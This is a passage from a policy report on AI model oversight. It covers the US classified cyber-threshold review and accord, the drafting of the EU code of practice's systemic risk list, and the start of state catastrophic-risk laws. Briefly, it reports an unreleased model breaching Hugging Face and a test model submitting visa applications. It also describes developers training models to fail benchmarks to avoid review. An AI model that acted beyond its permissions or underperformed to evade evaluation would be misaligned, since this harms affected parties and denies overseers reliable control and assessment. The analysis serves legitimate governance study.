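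The three agencies had to create a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model is covered. The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials. NIST isn't listed among those consulted. The wording could mean that the director sets the threshold, judges each model, or both. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) takes it to mean that the director decides which models qualify.

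The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

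Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

The order also states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models, but officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used one of those powers, export controls, to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Developers would probably consider this when deciding whether to join a voluntary review.

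A developer that declines the review can still have its model designated. On the day of the signing, Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, complained that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the designation (Breaking Defense). The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Still, the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without its developer's help, so a company that declines the review can probably avoid designation until release.

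The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen would not reach it unless the model was also good at hacking. President Biden's 2023 order also covered weapons of mass destruction and evasion of human control. Even a dangerous cyber model could escape review. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers might not take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It adds that a federal store of sensitive details about models could itself become a target.

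### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order doesn't classify the framework, but a White House official said the government still didn't have to "broadcast" it to everyone.

The next day, officials showed the document to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Almost everything known about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about these meetings.

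According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework describes a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the capabilities or the risks. One source told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The classified threshold may be more precise, but a company that hasn't seen it can't use it to tell whether its model is covered.

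The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, although the order itself does not. On the day the White House told developers about the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI (Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)). Once an open model is public, the NSA can download and test it without anyone's permission. But by then attackers can download it too, and nobody can withdraw it, so early access would be more valuable for open models than for closed ones.

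Other reported details cast doubt on Sacks's claim that the review won't delay releases. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are almost ready for the public. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees would have limited access to it. A 30-day review of a finished model could easily delay its release by most of a month.

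Late submission also means the government sees a model only after the developer has trained and tested it for months. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face in July had not yet been released, so a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent the breach.

| Part of the system | Status | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | Classified | They assess advanced cyber capabilities |
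| Threshold | Classified | Nothing about its level |
| Voluntary framework | Unclassified but unpublished | A partial outline from unnamed sources |
| Trusted partners | Undisclosed | No names, and no word on whether allied governments qualify |
| Participants | Each company can choose whether to say | OpenAI says it submitted Astra |
| Results | No duty to publish them | No agency seems to have announced a designation |

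OpenAI has given the clearest sign that the reviews are happening. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical on its own published scale, but outsiders can't tell whether the NSA considers it a covered frontier model.

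Other cases predate the framework. The government worked with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model (Forlini). In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", but didn't name any company that had provided an unreleased one (Defense One).

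### Requests to publish it

Members of Congress objected to the secrecy early on. In June, press reports said the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results for frontier models. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Budd supported the NSA's new role but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. He wrote that CAISI's public findings of security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. CAISI has since done some public work, including its part in DualChem.

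On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the president to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy non-profit, led the effort. Their letter accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. The White House didn't respond to CBS's repeated requests for comment, and it doesn't seem to have published the framework since.

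### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the administration turned to companies' internal controls and incident reporting. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page document, they committed to "four layers of controls and audits", which include internal evaluations, an outside audit and reviews by each company's board (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it appears to have no legal force.

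On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office. The other members include the vice president and the defence secretary, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a Wall Street Journal account of the charter. Sacks will participate from outside the government. The task force will review the risks of AI and how companies now report hacks and breaches, then recommend improvements that officials can make under existing law. It expects industry to do most of the risk management.

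The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which began a 120-day period (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on 12 February 2027, though officials can extend it. The members also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
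- biosecurity and dual-use applications
- "model control and accountability".

This is much broader than the NSA's threshold and closer to companies' lists. It could lead to a wider federal list, but a report on risks doesn't set a threshold, and the meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord, while Michael is responsible for a system that companies would use to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The leaders have already told companies that they won't tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Until Michael's protocols exist, companies have to guess what the task force expects them to report, and how quickly.

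The task force also planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection (NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*). The Justice Department created its own task force in a memorandum dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. It will advise on prosecutions and on how to judge companies' compliance measures (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*). Voluntary promises could therefore matter in an investigation even if nobody can enforce them directly.

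On 3 December, officials and the six signatories agreed on deadlines for the accord. By 31 December, the companies are to form internal teams, hire external auditors to monitor model safety, and announce how they will introduce controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

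These dates make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised. But each company hires its own auditor, and the announced milestones include no capability threshold. In October Kupor said the government would not just wait for companies to report that their work was done (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). He suggested that auditors could report to boards while officials kept the ability to check. The December dates, as the White House announced them, include no such check.

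### Why keep a threshold secret?

The White House hasn't published a detailed defence of its secrecy, but there are two good arguments for at least some of it.

A developer that wants to avoid a 30-day review could train its model to fail or refuse the exact tasks in a public benchmark, while leaving its general hacking skill intact. A developer that also knew the threshold could tune its model to score just below it. Published questions can also end up in training data by accident.

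A precise list could also guide attackers. Realistic cyber tests may involve unpatched flaws, or techniques that intelligence agencies use. Publishing the tasks would reveal these, along with the NSA's view of which attacks AI has made practical.

Both arguments are strong for the test tasks but weaker for the threshold, at least when it is stated in words. OpenAI has published its definition of a Critical cyber capability, and a hacker would probably learn little from it. The arguments hardly apply to most of the framework. Publishing a confidentiality clause would not help anyone train a model to beat the tests, and criminals would gain little from knowing how the government picks trusted partners. The government could remove the details that should stay secret, such as where officials store a submitted model, and publish the rest.

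### What secrecy costs

Because the threshold is classified, outside experts can't tell whether it is sensible. The NSA might have set it so high that only a model able to break into hardened military networks qualifies, or so low that it covers most new coding models. Researchers could compare and criticise company frameworks because the companies had published them.

Developers also cannot plan for the review. Suppose a company intends to give its model to trusted partners on 1 April and learns on 20 March that the model is covered. A full 30-day review would end on 19 April and delay the release by 18 days. If the company had known roughly where the threshold was, it could have tested the model in February, concluded that it was probably covered, and submitted it on 2 March, in time for the 1 April release.

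This uncertainty is worse for smaller companies. Three of the largest developers commented on the draft, but companies without an invitation to the August briefing had to decide whether to opt in to rules they hadn't seen. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that open-source developers can't tell whether they may submit their models at all, and fear that customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

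Secrecy also leaves room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump has in effect created a licensing regime without authority from Congress, and that his record of retaliation makes this dangerous. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls it de facto licensing, but his main objection is that it will be arbitrary and burdensome (Nolan).

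Anthropic's position shows why this concern is reasonable. The NSA, which decides whether the company's next model is covered, is part of the Defense Department. The department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models, and Anthropic is suing the department. The NSA is also a customer and has been using versions of Mythos, partly to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran (Defense One). There is no public evidence that either relationship has affected a designation, but outsiders would have no way to find out if it had.

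### Partial disclosure

The government could publish the categories and keep the test items secret. For example, it might say that a model is covered if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human direction, and list the broad types of system its tests use. Developers could then build their own tests to estimate how close their models are to the threshold. Some companies would still guess wrong near the boundary, but far fewer than under a definition that leaves its criteria unstated.

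The government could also publish a sample of the tasks, excluding any that reveal real vulnerabilities. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum made a similar suggestion to NIST. A public sample can also help catch cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials publish 100 tasks and keep another 100 of the same type and difficulty secret. If a model solves 80 of the public tasks but only 55 of the secret ones, it has probably trained on the public set, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 13 points. The government would base its decision on the secret tasks and would have to replace them over time, because running a test on a company's own computers risks exposing it.

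In August, senators proposed a different split in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked for an unclassified account of the process and standards the administration uses to decide when a model is risky enough to restrict, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked which legal powers it would use, including export controls. The public would then see the rules, and members of Congress could examine the rest. This would work only if some members or their staff had the technical skill to judge a cyber benchmark. Independent specialists with security clearances could help, much like the cleared company staff in Hersman's proposed fusion centre.

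The agencies have already shown that they can disclose a finding without the sensitive details. On 2 December, the Office of the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA announced that American AI companies had made discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. They didn't name the affected systems, but they said the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat and urged industry to speed up its security upgrades (The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*). In a similar notice, the agencies could disclose that a model had reached the cyber threshold, which broad category of skill was responsible and what the developer had done about it. Outsiders would still have to trust the NSA's tests, but they could at least compare its decisions across companies.

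## How four working groups wrote the EU list of systemic risks

The European Union published three drafts of its list of systemic risks before the final version, whereas the US government keeps its cyber threshold secret. The final list is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must assess its most advanced models for four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks.

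### What the AI Act left open

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, explains that legislators added them because these models attracted so much attention during the negotiations. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk has four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
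- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

The Act defines systemic risk but has no binding list of such risks. A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text, gives examples that range from major accidents to harmful bias, but recitals explain a law and don't create duties by themselves.

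A developer could therefore know it had to look for systemic risks but not which ones, or how much risk was acceptable. Article 56 left those details to a code of practice, which was supposed to identify the type, nature and sources of the risks. Formal European standards may eventually replace the code, but none existed yet, and the duties were due to take effect in August 2025.

The AI Office had doubts about settling the list this way. In a note in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), it pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every developer, including those that don't sign the code. It suggested that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines, but the list stayed in the code.

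### Who took part and who held the pen

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and held the first meeting on 30 September. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* puts attendance at nearly 1,000, and Gil Gasiola counts more than 1,400 contributors to the final text. Participants included AI developers, companies that build on their models, industry associations, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. The AI Office divided the work among four working groups and chose their chairs and vice-chairs.

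| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Governance | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

The office looked for expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and for a balance of gender and geography. Some of the people it chose had already worked on such lists. Bengio and Anderljung, for example, co-wrote the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues.

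The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. Other participants could speak at working group meetings or send written comments, usually within about two weeks. An initial consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. The chairs also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament, and received legal advice from the AI Office.

AI developers had separate workshops with the chairs, the first in October 2024, before there was a draft. The Commission justified these workshops by saying that the code is mainly addressed to developers. That is a fair reason to consult them closely, especially as signing is voluntary, but the workshops gave the companies more chances to influence the rules than their critics had.

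The Commission's account of the process doesn't mention any vote. When participants disagreed, the chairs decided, and they explained their main changes in notes attached to the second and third drafts. This was probably necessary, since a thousand people could hardly have agreed on every sentence in nine months, but it gave nine people the final word on the safety chapter. They were also short of time, and warned in the second draft that a passage might be unchanged only because they hadn't got to it yet.

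### The list, draft by draft

The number of risks that signatories had to treat as systemic fell from six to four in four months.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Treatment of other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories may identify more |
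| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Signatories must consider a second list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | A second list "for potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Signatories must follow a set process to look for more |

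The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) described most of the six risks in a sentence or less. The chairs asked participants what criteria should be used to decide whether a risk is systemic, which other risks should be on the list, and how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

In the second draft they published their own criteria. Some came from the legal definition, and others concerned the nature of the harm, such as how fast it happens and whether it can be reversed. The rest were practical: the risk had to be recognised in major international reports, a developer had to be able to assess it, and there had to be existing work by developers or scientists showing that assessment was possible.

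This draft moved automated AI research from its own entry into the entry on loss of control. OpenAI's list, by contrast, has a separate category for AI self-improvement. A model that only makes human researchers much faster could reach OpenAI's High level, but it might not count as a loss-of-control risk under the EU code if people still direct the work.

The December list kept large-scale discrimination but narrowed it to illegal discrimination that results from a model's own tendencies. This could happen, for example, when many employers or public agencies make decisions with systems built on the same biased model. The entry excluded deliberate misuse and lawful speech.

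In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs moved discrimination from the mandatory list to the weaker one, along with privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material, risks to democratic processes and many others. The chairs said they wanted the mandatory list to contain only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that other laws dealt better with some of the serious risks they had left out. These laws include the AI Act's rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

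A recruitment tool is an example of what they probably meant. The AI Act has separate rules for tools that screen job applicants, and the GDPR restricts what employers can do with applicants' data. A cheap, outdated model can also reject people unfairly, perhaps more often than an advanced one, but helping someone attack a power grid may take a frontier model.

Manipulation stayed on the list, but its definition changed several times. In November 2024 it included disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge. By March 2025 it covered models that cause individuals, on a large scale, to make harmful decisions. The final definition covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions threats to democracy and fundamental rights.

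### The dispute over fundamental rights

In March 2025, eight politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of the code. They included Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who represented the member states during Spain's presidency. The eight objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was now entirely voluntary, which they said the legislators had never intended.

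They mainly argued that the chairs had confused the question of which models the rules cover with the question of which risks developers of those models must assess. A model's capabilities help answer the first question. But once the rules cover a model, they argued, its developer must assess all the systemic risks it poses, including those that depend more on how many people use it than on how advanced it is. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, under which a platform is covered because of its size but must then assess a broad range of harms.

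A developer could adjust a popular chatbot to favour one party before an election. The model would be no more capable, but it could influence millions of voters. On the legislators' reading, the developer must assess that risk, whereas under the third draft it could probably have been left out unless the influence amounted to harmful manipulation.

The politicians also argued in the letter that a code of practice can't narrow the essential rules of a law, because EU court rulings reserve those rules for the legislature. They asked Virkkunen to reject any code that failed to protect rights and democracy.

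Civil society groups had similar complaints. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) had argued in its comments on the first draft (CDT 2024) that the list paid too little attention to well-documented harms to fundamental rights and too much to theoretical safety risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected to the extra condition that a risk had to come from the capabilities that made a model powerful enough to fall under the rules.

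Civil society groups said in a joint letter that, in practice, outside assessors would examine only the risks a developer had chosen, and the developer could refuse to tell its business customers about the others (CDT, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* notes that the code had separated risks into two tiers from the beginning.

The chairs had a good textual argument, because the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" are in the Act. But Recital 110 names harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk, which is hard to reconcile with leaving them up to developers. The legislators seem to have been right that the third draft went too far, though that doesn't make every discriminatory output of a large model a systemic risk.

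The final text is a partial compromise. It keeps the same four mandatory risks but requires signatories to search for others, starting from a list of risk types that includes risks to fundamental rights. The chairs also added two entries to the list of possible sources of systemic risk: the capability to cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights, and a tendency to disregard human values such as those rights.

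But CDT's extra condition remained. A developer can consider discrimination, conclude that less advanced models discriminate just as badly, and decide that the risk isn't systemic. The developer has to explain how it identified the risks in its report to the AI Office, so officials can at least question that decision.

### Hugging Face's objections

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, objected to most of what the chairs had put on the list. In *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the first draft, the company argued that the list concentrated on remote dangers and neglected accidental harm from badly designed products. Its example was the worldwide computer outage caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024. A similar failure could follow if critical systems came to depend on faulty AI-written code.

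It accepted that cyber offence and discrimination rested on specific models of harm. It considered manipulation too dependent on context to assess in the model alone, and said automated AI research at most made other risks worse. It proposed grouping the risks by how the harm comes about: unsuitable use in critical settings, weak information security at large scale, and a drastic increase in the scale of existing abuse.

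Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) was more critical, arguing that only cyber offence, of the four risks in the third draft, was concrete enough to measure. The company wanted the other three (CBRN risks, manipulation and loss of control) moved to the optional list, at least until the next review. It argued that large companies could afford to produce some sort of test for a vague risk, but small open-source developers depend on shared scientific methods, which didn't exist for these three. The chairs had said in published answers that the rules would probably apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Hugging Face doubted this because small teams were increasingly building models close to the state of the art.

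Hugging Face has a commercial interest in rules that open developers can easily meet, and some of its scepticism now looks mistaken. It described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, which shows that a developer can fail to contain its own model. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was also treating its models as potentially dangerous in biology.

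Hugging Face was more convincing in its suspicion that the chairs had chosen risks that large developers already tested for, since those companies would be more willing to sign. The criteria in the second draft partly support this, because they treated developers' existing work on a risk as a reason to include it. The chairs deleted the practical criteria in March, but the four remaining risks were all close to categories in company frameworks. Even manipulation had a counterpart, because OpenAI tracked persuasion until April. Staying close to the company frameworks made the code easier to adopt, but it also made the chairs less likely to include a risk that the companies had neglected.

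### What Appendix 1 contains

The final list is in Appendix 1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Its four parts cover types of risk, their nature, their sources, and the four "specified" risks that every signatory must assess.

The five types, which come from the Act's definition, are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment, non-human welfare and concentration of power. Signatories must draw on these examples when they compile their own list of possible risks.

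The part on the nature of risks helps signatories decide which of them are systemic. Three characteristics are essential: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Six others also count towards a risk being systemic. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities or number of users, develop faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or allow a small number of people to cause disproportionate harm.

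The sources of risk form the longest part, with 37 entries in three groups.

| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Cyber-offence, help with CBRN weapons, manipulation, long-horizon planning, evading oversight, self-replication, automating AI research, controlling physical systems |
| Propensities | 10 | Misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias, a tendency to make things up, power-seeking, colluding with other AI models |
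| Affordances and other sources | 13 | Access to tools, number of users, safeguards that attackers can remove, weak security, the balance between attack and defence |

An affordance is something a model's setup or surroundings allow it to do. For example, a model that can write harmful code poses more risk if it can also run that code on the open internet.

Almost all nine entries in the 2023 list by Shevlane and colleagues have a counterpart among the 14 capabilities, although political strategy appears only as general strategising. The chairs used the term "dangerous model capabilities" in the first draft. They dropped "dangerous" in the second and explained that a capability isn't a risk in itself, since many are also useful. A signatory that finds one of the capabilities in a model therefore has to take it into account, but doesn't have to conclude that the model is dangerous.

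The specified risks are broader than the capabilities behind them.

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Making it significantly easier for malicious people to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or increasing the damage they can do; also accidents |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure |
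| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

None of the four risks comes with a threshold, so each signatory has to define its own levels. The phrase "significantly lowering the barriers" doesn't specify how much lower the barriers must be, and neither did "substantially" in President Biden's executive order.

### Following one risk through the code

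The code turns an entry on the list into a series of duties. A hypothetical developer whose new model is good at finding software flaws, for example, must complete a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model falls under the systemic-risk rules, and at least two weeks before launch. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

Cyber offence is a specified risk, so the developer can't dismiss it as irrelevant. The developer starts by writing scenarios. In one, a criminal group uses the model to find an unknown flaw in software that runs electricity substations, then cuts off power to a city.

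The developer must next define measurable "risk tiers" for cyber offence, based on capabilities and sometimes on other measures as well. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. This developer might set Tier 1 at helping a skilled attacker work faster, Tier 2 at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in ordinary software without human help, and Tier 3 at doing the same in hardened industrial systems. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

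Evaluators then test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests that might reveal something unexpected. The developer combines the results with outside information, such as records of past attacks, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". This is looser than the quantitative risk thresholds Koessler and colleagues discussed, though Anderljung helped write both documents.

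When the model reaches Tier 2, the developer may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable under criteria it set in advance, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that underestimate the model's capabilities, later improvements to the model, and users who get around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the developer must add protections, restrict access or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment. The decision doesn't require the AI Office's approval.

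The developer explains its decision in a model report, which it must give to the AI Office by the time it launches the model. The report includes:

- why the developer considers the risk acceptable, and what would make that conclusion wrong
- all relevant test results, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation
- an estimate of the risk with and without safeguards
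- any available reports by outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none
- how the developer expects its models to change over the next six months.

A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version with the main justification. For its most capable models, it generally has to send an update at least every six months. It publishes only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

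These reports give the AI Office much of what O'Brien and colleagues wanted the US government to receive, but they arrive late. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability halfway through training could wait until launch, months later, to include it in a model report. The code also lets companies redact whatever national security laws require them to. If the NSA had told an American developer that its model was above the classified cyber threshold, the developer might have to leave this out of its report to the EU.

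Testing continues after launch. The developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as no more dangerous than one already judged safe. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, and it can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

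### Reporting a serious incident

If the model contributes to serious harm, the deadline for reporting it depends on the kind of harm and runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must file a report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
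| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Suppose the developer learns on 1 March that criminals used its model to disable the substations, causing irreversible damage. Its first report is due by 3 March and must describe the harm, the chain of events and the response so far. If it files that day, an update is due by 31 March. If it resolves the incident on 10 April, its final report, including a root cause analysis, is due by 9 June.

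Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. A developer whose safeguards stop an attack at the last moment may have to revise its model report, but it doesn't have to file an incident report. By contrast, the voluntary US practices for incidents during training include reporting near misses.

The code covers incidents throughout a model's life, including development. The Hugging Face breach looks like the kind of event the chairs wrote the five-day deadline for. But the model responsible had not been released, and it is unclear how the rules apply to a model that its developer has never placed on the EU market.

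### Signing, updating and enforcing the code

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta refused, but the AI Act still applies to it, and it must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties. Gil Gasiola points out that the code could also become the benchmark by which officials judge companies that haven't signed it. Following the code isn't conclusive proof that a signatory has complied with the law.

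The code has already affected one company's list: the document that OpenAI wrote for regulators in 2026 covers all four specified risks, including manipulation.

The EU list is harder to change than a company's. The AI Office can encourage an update, but under the third draft, signatories would have to sign the new version. When the chairs published the final text, they asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in very rare cases. A two-year schedule would put the first review in mid-2027.

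The search for additional risks makes the list somewhat more flexible. Signatories must consider relevant information from the AI Office and from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the office. If the panel warns of a new danger, they must consider it even if nobody has amended Appendix 1.

The panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert if a model seems to pose a concrete risk at EU level or to meet the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then investigate, and may place a model under the stricter rules even if its developer used fewer than 10^25 operations to train it.

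The chairs were more worried that this compute threshold would cover too many models. They wrote the code for 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise it, add criteria based on capabilities, or give developers a quick way to show that a model isn't at the frontier.

They also asked for more staff, with 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. With 15 companies and an update every six months, the unit could receive 30 long technical reports a year on the companies' leading models alone. Someone has to understand each report well enough to notice a weak test or a tier the developer has set too high. According to the chairs, nobody at the office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments.

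The Commission informally promised signatories a year of leniency after the rules took effect in August 2025. If they didn't keep every commitment immediately, the AI Office would assume good faith and help them comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers.

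## State laws that define catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic AI risk. The laws define the risk mainly by harm, such as the death of more than 50 people, and developers have to work out for themselves which capabilities could cause that harm. California passed the first of these laws in September 2025, three months after a group of academics advised its governor on frontier AI.

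### The California working group

California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of the later law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. The same month, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, for a report on how the state should govern generative AI. The three led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

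*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 contributors, all from Stanford, Berkeley, Harvard or the Carnegie Endowment. Two of them, Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel, were also vice-chairs for the EU code. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who also worked on the code, reviewed the draft report.

The group published that draft in March 2025 with an online feedback form and received more than 60 submissions. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. The final report of 17 June summarises the criticism without naming anyone. It doesn't mention a vote, and the group kept its view on many disputed points.

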